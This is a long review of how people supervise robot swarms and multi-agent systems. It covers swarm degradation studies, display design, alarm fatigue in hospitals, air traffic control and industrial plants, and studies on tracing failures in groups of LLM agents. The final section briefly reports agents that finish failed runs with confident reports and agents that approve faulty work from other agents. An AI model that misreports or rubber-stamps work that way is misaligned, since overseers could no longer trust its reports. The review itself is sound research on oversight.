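Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested how well people judge whether a whole group of robots is behaving properly, which is a different skill from noticing that one drone has stopped. The 72 participants, recruited online, watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In each video, some robots followed the rules for gathering at a point, flocking in one direction or spreading out, while the others moved at random and ignored their neighbours. Viewers had to name the behaviour or answer that there was none.

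In the first video of each behaviour, half the robots moved at random. After a correct answer, Walker raised the random share halfway to 100% for the next video of that behaviour, from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. After a wrong answer, the share dropped halfway back towards 50%. On average, people still recognised a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random, which left only about 300 following the rules. Lucky guesses counted as recognition, so the real limit may be somewhat lower. Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise, as Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) also report in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*. Watching for longer clearly helped only with flocking, where the robots take time to align. Several participants said they let their eyes unfocus and waited for a pattern to appear.

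Six of the 24 videos showed only random movement, and people identified these less often than they identified any of the three behaviours. They tended to see a pattern where there was none. This was a reasonable guess, since three quarters of the videos contained one, but a supervisor who makes this mistake misses a complete breakdown of coordination.

People can recognise a flock even when most of its members have dropped out, but this ability may also make it harder for them to notice the dropouts. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge when a flock was degrading and by how much. They defined degradation as robots breaking away from the group's consensus. Participants were "not competent" at either judgement, which confirmed the result of an earlier experiment.

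A robot that flies its own course is closer to a coordination failure than a vanished drone is, because it looks normal until someone compares it with its neighbours. Human observers quickly noticed such a mismatch among Kaminka and Tambe's three helicopters, but a flock can have many more robots. Degradation still doesn't fully match the definition of a coordination failure, because a robot that stops following its neighbours is no longer working as designed.

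Software may do better at this task. Capiola and colleagues also found that how the simulated robots clustered correlated with the swarm's reliability. A display could therefore show the supervisor a measure of clustering, but the researchers had not yet found the best way to calculate it in real time.

In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms* (2023), Bullock, Noyes and colleagues asked people to watch a simulated search-and-rescue swarm, detect degraded behaviour and decide whether faulty or malicious robots had caused it. Both tasks proved difficult, and accuracy depended on the kind of degradation. Some participants interacted with the swarm much more than others, but they were not significantly more accurate. The researchers expect supervisors to need specific training.

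Other experiments test whether people trust a degraded swarm. In *The Effects of Asset Degradation on Human Trust in Swarms*, Capiola and colleagues (2020) showed people recordings of swarms searching for targets, in which different shares of the robots were degraded, and found that the share affected trust. The participants could only watch, and their pay did not depend on how well the swarm did. Trust is also an indirect measure of detection, because someone may lose trust in a swarm that finds few targets without noticing that any robots have broken away.

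### When a swarm needs time to settle

A supervisor who notices disorder in a swarm may make it worse by acting at once, because the swarm may need time to settle after one command before it can respond well to the next. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence" because leaving the swarm alone during that time helps it.

The flocking rules in Walker's simulations show how this can happen. A few robots act as leaders and turn to the heading the operator orders. Robots close to a leader copy it, and the rest take the average heading of their neighbours. If the swarm is flying north and the operator orders it east, the leaders and the robots near them turn first. Those further away have some neighbours flying north and others flying east, so for a while they fly north-east. The swarm looks disordered during this time even though the command is spreading as it should.

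If the operator now tries to correct this temporary confusion by ordering the swarm south-east, the leaders turn again before the first command has reached the far side. Some robots are still flying north, some east and some south-east, and the swarm stretches. Robots respond only to neighbours within a fixed distance, so if a wider gap opens, the two parts no longer influence each other and may never rejoin. A delay in the display increases the risk, because the operator sees the old heading and may conclude that the swarm did not respond to the command.

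While a swarm is still settling, its performance improves at first if the supervisor leaves it alone and declines only later, so the supervisor can step in too early as well as too late. The fan-out formula is instead based on the assumption that a robot's performance gets worse the longer its user ignores it.

Early disorder is therefore a poor sign of failure, as it was in the simulated warehouse while its jam was clearing. One remedy is to measure how long the group normally takes to settle after a command and treat disorder that lasts longer as a possible failure. A display could count down this time.

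People can also learn when to wait. In an experiment Walker describes, participants timed their commands better as they gained experience with a swarm. But they could practise on the same kind of swarm repeatedly, whereas a supervisor may see a particular jam only once.

Hussein and Abbass cite a related result from simulated searches for scattered objects. Even simple swarms did better by themselves than when people controlled the robots' individual actions. Steering many robots by hand is slow, so this doesn't prove that the people stepped in too early. The same research found that people were better at adapting to unstructured environments, which is a reason to keep a supervisor who intervenes less often.

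### Showing every robot or summarising the group

The display partly determines whether a supervisor can tell a swarm that is settling from one that is failing. Walker compared four displays in an experiment with 26 people and 256 simulated robots. In each 30-second trial, the participant predicted the swarm's final outline by drawing it on a touch screen.

Walker scored each drawing as the area shared by the drawn and actual outlines, divided by the total area the two covered. If the outlines are the same size, a score of 50% means that two thirds of each lies inside the other.

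| Display | Numbers needed to draw it | Average score | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading of every robot | 768 | 50.5% | Nothing, but the viewer has to work out the group's shape |
| Two ellipses and a centre point | 34 | 51.2% | Individual robots and their headings |
| Up to eight robots at the edge | at most 16 | 45.5% | Everything inside the edge |
| A sample of robots spread through the swarm | 2 to 256 | 46.9% | Most of the robots between those shown |

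In the second display, the outer ellipse enclosed the whole swarm and the inner one enclosed the middle half. People predicted the outline about as well from these two ellipses as from all 256 robots, and less well from only selected robots. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) report the same pattern in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*. This varied with the swarm's behaviour, and when it was spreading out, the selected robots worked about as well as the two best displays.

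The summary did well partly because the task was about the group's outline. If two robots in the middle of the swarm blocked each other, both ellipses would barely change. A larger jam might show up, because robots crowding together on one side would pull the inner ellipse off centre, but the supervisor still could not see which robots were jammed or which one to move first. A list of every robot's status would show the individual robots but leave out how they affect one another.

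Hunt and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests a similar tradeoff. Summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload by leaving out detail, but operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose a fault.

FleetScape combined both kinds of display. Its main view was a three-dimensional miniature of the site, with a flat overview map and a text list of each drone's status beside it. The miniature showed a selected drone in detail and the others as simple markers. Zooming in hid the drones outside the chosen area. An early version automatically followed the selected drone, but pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission, so the designers replaced the automatic following with a gentler zoom. Most pilots worked mainly from the miniature and used the list to respond to alerts.

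Two pilots wanted to group the drones by building so that they could monitor groups instead of individuals. That would shorten the list, but if two drones from different groups got in each other's way, they would appear in separate entries.

*The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of people who saw data of different quality and found no significant difference in how many casualties they identified correctly. The researchers concluded that data quality had no impact on completing the task, though a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect. Seeing how the robots affect one another also matters less for finding casualties than for detecting a jam.

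### Failures that lie only between robots

None of these experiments required people to find a failure in which every robot was working as designed. The problem was a drone that vanished, a lost GPS signal, or robots that stopped following the group. An experimenter could stage a real coordination failure with few resources by showing people two clips of robots waiting at a crossing. In one clip, each robot would be waiting for the next in a loop, and in the other, the queue would be about to clear. The time people took to tell the clips apart, with and without arrows showing which robot was waiting for which, would measure the skill that a floor controller needs.

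Experimenters may also remove such failures from a task by letting the robots fix them. In *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) had 18 people work in pairs to direct nine real robots that pushed objects across a floor. Several robots had to surround an object and push at the same time. If their formation broke, they automatically stopped and approached the object again, so the operators didn't have to detect the problem. The screen also marked faulty robots with a blinking red exclamation point.

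The experiment compared ways for two operators to coordinate. The best combined talking with seeing each other's actions on screen, which fits what researchers observed in shuttle mission control. Patel and colleagues also describe earlier work in which operators did worse when they shared a pool of robots than when each had their own, because two people could give the same robot conflicting goals. Robotaxi assistants share a pool of requests, but such conflicts are less likely if only one assistant handles each request.

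*An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes software that warns supervisors about likely coordination failures among robots exploring a disaster area. The robots are out of contact for long periods. Whenever one returns with news, the software simulates many ways the mission could continue and checks for problems such as two robots missing a planned meeting, several attempting the same rescue, or too many exploring one small region. In one example, a robot's breakdown reduced another's chance of making its meeting by up to 41%, depending on when and where the first one failed. A person under time pressure could easily overlook that connection.

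Another example resembles a livelock. The supervisor tells a robot to help any disabled robot nearby but forgets to exclude those it has already tried to help. If a rescue fails, the robot returns to exploring, sees the same disabled robot and tries again, possibly many times. In 20,000 random simulations, the estimated chance of this was 0.015%. The software reached a similar estimate, 0.013%, with 500 simulations by deliberately triggering the events that lead to it.

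At that rate, the problem would occur in roughly one mission in 7,000. A supervisor warned about every possible failure of this kind would see very few of them happen. The warning is still worthwhile before the robot leaves, when correcting the instruction takes a few seconds, but it would be a distraction during the mission. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left the choice of thresholds to future work, along with any test of whether the alerts help people.

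## Alarm fatigue: experiments, alarm records and attempts to reduce it

Even a correct alert can do harm if it makes the supervisor slower to react to the next one. People use "alarm fatigue" for several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

False alarms cause distrust. If most of the deadlocks reported on a floor controller's screen turn out to be ordinary queues, the controller stops believing the reports. Nuisance alarms, which are correct but need no action, cause habituation. If the fleet software nearly always clears deadlocks by itself, the controller may believe every report and still stop looking up, because looking up has never been any use. Overload happens when too many alarms arrive at once. If a voltage dip makes two hundred robots report faults within a minute, even a controller who trusts every alarm and wants to check them all can't. Overload can happen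 on someone's first day, whereas distrust and habituation build up with exposure.

A more accurate detector would reduce the distrust but would not prevent the flood. It also would not reduce the habituation, because those reports were already accurate.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing and attending to something else while it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and missed problems should weaken reliance, because people start checking the instruments again after an alarm has failed to sound.

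Dixon and Wickens tested this in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). People flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an automatic alert. They handled system failures worse when an unreliable alert tended to give false alarms, and did worse at their other tasks when it tended to miss failures. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots complied less with their alert as it gave more false alarms, but they flew better. Lowering an alert's threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed conflicts, so the pilots may have felt able to look away from the traffic display for longer.

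However, the two effects are not fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and hurt overall performance more than misses did. Designers who set thresholds low may therefore underestimate how much false alarms harm performance.

Wickens and Dixon also estimated, from the combined results of 20 studies, that an aid has to be about 70% reliable to help at all (*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 2007). Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

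This figure is hard to apply to rare failures because reliability here usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly gives no alarm. In the base-rate calculation for deadlocks, the detector was 99% reliable in this sense, yet only about 1% of its alarms were real. A detector that never sounded would have been right in 99.99% of the checks. When failures are rare, the share of alarms that are real is a better guide to whether supervisors will keep responding.

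### Alarm records from intensive care

In 2010 a monitored patient died at a prestigious US medical center after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes this case and shows how many alarms staff on such units face.

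Researchers stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for the 31 days of March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then used all the stored signals to judge 12,671 alarms for six dangerous or potentially dangerous heart rhythms, and found that 88.8% were false. The proportion of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. One patient set off 45% of the judged alarms, because the heart's signal was weak at most of the electrodes and the monitor missed beats that were clear at another. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false,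 about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

Some false alarms were hard to recognise at the bedside. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but displayed only two. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, only one of the seven views was clean enough to show that the alarm was false. Often that view was not displayed, and a nurse would have had to print out all seven to see it. In those cases, as with the blocked warehouse aisle, the system had recorded the relevant information but did not display it.

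Even perfectly accurate monitors would have raised many alarms that required no action. Drew and colleagues found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, so more than nine in ten of these true alarms were nuisance alarms. The 12 longer episodes occurred in six patients, and all were life-threatening.

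### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses reacted to them. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured nurses' reactions in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, using up to six small cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on an ordinary ward led to action or should have.

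The researchers timed how long a nurse outside a child's room took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm. They compared this time with the number of alarms needing no action that the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
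| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw times on the ward show a less clear pattern. The median response time there was 9.8 minutes after few alarms and 8.3 minutes after 80 or more, but very long waits became more common. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer, while after few alarms the slowest quarter took about 18 minutes or longer. Nurses may have answered some alarms from these children as quickly as before and given up on others. Only 58 alarms fell in the 80-or-more group, though, so a few children could account for much of the pattern.

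The slower responses are consistent with alarm fatigue, but Bonafide and colleagues studied too few nurses and patients to rule out other explanations. A child who sets off many alarms may also create more work, and a busy nurse will respond late even to an alarm they take seriously. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points out that nurses often care for several monitored patients and have to choose between simultaneous alarms. The nurses in the children's hospital also had little information to help them choose, because the text message on their phones gave only a room number and the word "monitor".

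A larger study by Bonafide's group filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action and that the median response time was 10.4 minutes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in about a minute. They also responded faster if they had only one patient, were early in their shift, or had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. These differences suggest that the nurses were judging which alarms were likely to matter, not ignoring all of them. Because only 1 in 235 alarms needed action, a slow response to the rest was often reasonable, though it was risky in the rare serious case that starts with an ordinary-looking alarm.

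Nurses with less than a year's experience were quicker too. Habituation that builds up over years could explain this, but so could a beginner's caution. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though the survey was small and relied on self-reports. Researchers do not agree on how to measure alarm fatigue, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that nobody has established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

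### Why air traffic controllers seem less affected

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alarms from software that warns when two aircraft are about to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 495 such alerts to see whether controllers had begun to ignore them. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they missed more true alerts or responded more slowly. The data came from five facilities, according to a conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

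The controllers were watching the traffic themselves and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. The alert supplemented their own judgment, and they could quickly check it against the radar. A nurse in the corridor can't see the patient and has to walk to the room to find out whether the alarm is real. In addition, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true, while 99 in 100 alarms on the children's ward needed no action.

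Many unanswered alerts are unnecessary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) used how long alerts lasted and when controllers responded to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. A record of ignored alarms is therefore poor evidence of alarm fatigue unless someone has checked which alarms mattered.

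The reassuring result may not hold where a much larger share of alerts is false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace over 11 months and judged 313 false, so controllers there would have seen a real alert about twice a year.

Wickens and colleagues found one exception, in conflicts that were hard to picture from the aircraft's paths. In these conflicts, controllers relied on the alert system more but complied with its alerts less. Floor controllers may respond to deadlock alarms the same way if their map does not show which robot is waiting for which.

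### The flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several connected units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In one of them a valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that could not drain. The vessel overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and the liquid broke a pipe there that was not built to carry it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded roughly five hours after the first disturbance. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

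The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty had to deal with 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The priority rankings didn't help them much, because the refinery had classed 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority. The operators' displays also lacked an overview comparing the flow into the unit with the flow out. That comparison could have revealed the blocked vessel even though the valve's own status was wrong.

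Distrust and habituation explain little of this, because nobody could have read, understood and acted on alarms at that rate, however much they trusted them. Fewer alarms in the last 11 minutes might not have saved the plant, since the liquid had been building up for hours. The operators needed the overview much earlier, while they still had time to ask where the liquid was going.

HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms stand out and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on a person's response to an alarm. Trading firms installed hard blocks for the same reason. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998), in *Alarming performance*, surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that HSE's research found that the refinery's problems were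 widespread in industry.

### How many alarms are acceptable

Two documents set most of the numerical targets that plants now use. EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, publishes a guide known as EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), is the current one. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and updated it in 2016. A table in Emerson's reprint of an article from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives typical targets based on these documents:

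| Measure, per operator | Target | Act if |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | below 288 | above 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | below 12 | above 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | above 3 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | below 1% | above 5% |

IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, defines an alarm flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. HSE set the same limit of ten alarms for the first ten minutes after a major upset. At Milford Haven, the rate reached 25 times that limit. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* calls the ten-alarm target challenging and mentions an offshore platform whose control system had more than 10,000 separate alarms.

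The targets appear to rest more on engineers' judgement of what an operator can handle, informed by experience and surveys of working plants, than on experiments that found performance dropping at a particular alarm rate. Ten alarms in ten minutes leaves one minute for each, which is enough to acknowledge a familiar alarm and open a valve but may be far too little to diagnose an unfamiliar one. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) explains the basis for its targets in detail, but *Chemical Engineering* says companies often copy the numbers into their own reports. A company that runs robots should be wary of copying them, since it may take much longer to untangle a jam of robots than to respond to a high tank level.

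A low alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that operators pay attention. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, says the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. That is only slightly above the target of 288 and below the level at which the table calls for action, but the operators had evidently learned that most of the alarms did not matter. The plant also had a problem with alarm floods, and during one incident it produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute.

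### Removing alarms that need no action

Training people to respond better has a modest effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), intensive care nurses received a manual on handling alarms. The share of alarms they checked, interpreted and acted on rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, but they still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half. Most other attempts change the alarms instead.

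The simplest change is to silence alarms that require no action. Drew and colleagues counted 4,361 audible alarms for a heart rhythm that guidelines say needs no treatment. The manufacturer had set this alarm to show a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to two beeps. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because the heart rate hovered around 130 to 135, just above the limit of 130, and nobody had raised the limit.

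Boston Medical Center achieved one of the largest published reductions in alarms. Whalen and colleagues report in *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (2014) that changes to default settings cut audible alarms on a cardiac unit by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and that staff saw no harm to patients from missed events. But such harm is rare enough that a short trial can miss it. In San Francisco, only six patients in five units had long, life-threatening episodes of ventricular tachycardia in a month. If a new setting caused staff to miss one such patient in ten, a trial with six such patients would have a 53% chance of showing no misses.

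Alarms that need no action may also carry information. Stanton cites research in which operators acted on few of their alarms and used the rest to keep track of what the plant was doing. Honeywell's *Synopsis* reports that operators at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B were used to a lot of alarm activity and resisted cuts, possibly for this reason. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may require a tenfold reduction in alarms, and that companies struggle to achieve this while keeping operators aware of the plant's state.

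Hiding routine alerts is most dangerous when a failure shows up only as a change in their number. If Waymo had hidden its cars' routine questions about dark traffic signals to reduce its staff's workload, it would also have hidden the surge in questions during the San Francisco blackout, unless it still displayed a count of them.

### Waiting before the alarm sounds

Many alarms stop by themselves within seconds, so a short delay can prevent them. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues recorded 6,196 alarms for heart-trace changes that can indicate poor blood supply. Only 9% lasted longer than a minute. Doctors count such a change as a sign of poor supply only if it lasts at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have removed the other 91% without losing any alarms that met the definition.

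*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found a similar pattern in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds could therefore remove at most 87% of them, but the study did not test a delay. It would also postpone every real alarm by 30 seconds, which is tolerable when a patient's condition changes slowly but too long when the heart has stopped.

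A delay can hide a failure completely if the failure keeps stopping and starting again before the delay ends. A baby whose oxygen repeatedly drops for 25 seconds and recovers would never trigger an alarm with a 30-second delay. Two robots in a livelock that repeatedly block each other for 20 seconds and back up would not trigger it either, because each retreat restarts the delay. A second alarm that counts short events over ten minutes would catch both.

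### Ranking alarms

The quick responses to lethal heart rhythms suggest that ranking alarms can work when people can tell the urgent ones apart. This requires using the top rank sparingly, but at Milford Haven 87% of alarms had it. Ranking also doesn't make alarms more accurate. In San Francisco, the alarm for a stopped heart had the most urgent sound, and 67% of those alarms were false.

Designers usually rank each type of alarm separately, which works badly for failures that arise between machines. A single "waiting" message from a robot deserves a low rank, but twelve of them from different robots may mean that a junction has closed. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where an overloaded operator may never connect a slow series of medium-severity alerts from different parts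 of a network.

### One alarm for one cause

Grouping alarms that share a cause is a better remedy for alarm floods. Sizewell B has four redundant sets of reactor protection equipment, each with its own alarms. According to Honeywell, applying the rule "one cause, one alarm" to this equipment allowed the number of alarms to be cut from 696 to 233. These figures count the alarms that the system can raise, so the number that operators saw may have fallen by a different proportion.

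At Sizewell B, a group alarm comes on as soon as any alarm in the group does. If a second alarm in the group then comes on, the operator may see no change. This is a serious omission for redundant equipment, because losing two sets out of four may be an emergency, while losing one only calls for a repair. The group alarm should therefore sound again for each new alarm, or at least show how many are active.

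Grouping alarms by cause also depends on identifying each alarm's cause correctly. Software that attributes thirty stopped robots to one blocked aisle will usually be right, but it may wrongly include a robot that stopped nearby because its battery was overheating.

### Suppressing alarms

Alarms can be suppressed, or hidden, either by an operator or by software that classifies them as irrelevant in the plant's current state. At Sizewell B, operators can "shelve" an alarm that keeps repeating, which takes it off the list. Honeywell says that without measures such as grouping and shelving, the station would have averaged about 6,500 alarms a day.

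Someone may forget a shelved alarm, or a filter may remove too much, as when Citigroup's risk team missed most of a mistaken order. An automatic time limit on each suppression reduces this risk. Suppressing an alarm that reports that a detector has stopped working is more dangerous. When movement disturbed the heart signal, the monitors in San Francisco first showed a silent message. If the disturbance continued, they stopped checking for dangerous rhythms and sounded a continuous tone. A nurse who had switched off that tone as a nuisance could have taken the quiet monitor to mean that the patient was stable, much as FirstEnergy's operators trusted their silent alarm screen.

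Conklin and colleagues propose suppressing more alerts when the operator is busier. Their example is a submarine sailor who runs the combat systems and also reviews security alerts, with an AI model's explanations of them. Software would estimate the sailor's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it changes course. When the workload is high, the software would handle low-value alerts itself and show the sailor only the riskiest.

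An intrusion would do the most damage at the busiest moments. The design therefore estimates the risk of an attack separately and shows more alerts when outside connections are open, even if the sailor is busy. It keeps every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly makes the sailor review a sample, partly because people who see only what the software selects may start to approve it without thinking. Nobody has tested the design yet, and Conklin and colleagues only hypothesize that a submarine's surroundings predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

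## Experiments on failures among AI agents and how they are found

*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for groups of AI agents, reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. An agent that has misunderstood its task usually ends with a fluent, confident report instead of the error code a crashed program would leave. To find the failure, someone has to compare the result with a known answer or read what the agents wrote.

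### How a group of agents is set up

Each agent has a memory of what it has done so far, tools such as web search, and written instructions that give it a role. Magentic-One, a general-purpose system that researchers often test, has five agents, including one that operates a web browser, one that reads local files, and an "orchestrator" that leads the others. Agents pass their results to each other in messages or shared files.

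Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare four ways to organise a group:

- Independent agents work without contact, and a final step joins their results without checking them.
- In a centralized group, a lead agent divides up the task, and the others report only to it.
- In a decentralized group, nobody leads, and all the agents debate until they settle on an answer.
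- A hybrid group has a lead agent, but the others can also send one another some messages directly.

The software normally logs every message and every use of a tool. Researchers call the log of one run a trace.

### What goes wrong in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces from seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. Six experts labeled the traces, revising their definitions until they agreed well (a kappa of 0.88), and the researchers then built an AI judge to label more traces. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

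Misalignment between agents made up about 32% of the failures, but this includes two kinds of failure that an agent working alone could also produce. In 13.2% of all failures, an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, and in 7.4%, an agent drifted away from its task. The remaining 12% or so were mostly agents that failed to ask for clarification, restarted a conversation or ignored what another agent had told them. The checking class includes a further 9.1% in which an agent approved faulty work, often another agent's. Adding all of these to the 12% would bring the share of failures between agents to about 21%.

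*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures among agents that had to estimate a probability. In one, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence into a confident estimate because none of them checked what they had received. Each agent's contribution could look reasonable to someone who read it on its own.

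Failures of this kind can be too rare to show up in a small sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific kinds of failure. A random sample of 50 traces contained every broad class but only 81% of the specific kinds, and finding 99% of them took about 2,000 traces. The rarest kinds included poor information sharing and agents refusing to revise their view in a disagreement.

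An alarm for repeated steps would also be a poor way for a supervisor to detect failures, although repetition can be a sign of livelock. In tests with the model Gemini 3 Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Agents often try a step again as a normal part of exploring a problem.

### Naming the agent and the step

When a run fails, its developers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs from 127 systems, or about 27 minutes per run. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

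The researchers then asked the model GPT-4o to find the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages each method's results over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
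|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than guessing at identifying the step, and no method did much better than guessing at the step. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero. The judgements were more useful when combined over all the runs of the hand-built system, where each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve first, but it would not help a supervisor deal with a particular run.

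Later methods do better, but how much better depends heavily on the test. *ReCast* (2026) reports that its method found the right step in 84% of runs in one newer collection, compared with 54% for GPT-5.6 Luna reading one step at a time. In another collection, with runs from the same two kinds of system that Zhang and colleagues used, the method reached only 36% and 27%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on Zhang and colleagues' own runs, but every method was still much worse at naming the step than at naming the agent. Failures are also still harder to trace in groups of agents than in single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses a newer, larger collection of about 12,000 failed runs, leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of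 them.

Some of the high scores may reflect how people labeled the failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their own test runs. Most of the failures in those runs were customer-service tasks that an agent gave up on, and by convention giving up is labeled near the end of a run. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action that had made the goal impossible to reach, and found such an action in only 66 of them. In the other 89%, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, so there was no single wrong action to find. They propose giving a method credit only for what it adds to the best rule based on position. After this correction, several published methods keep a clear advantage on other collections of runs.

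Looking for one decisive step may therefore be the wrong way to explain many failures, as it was for the Flash Crash. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a test that allows several defensible causes for the same failure.

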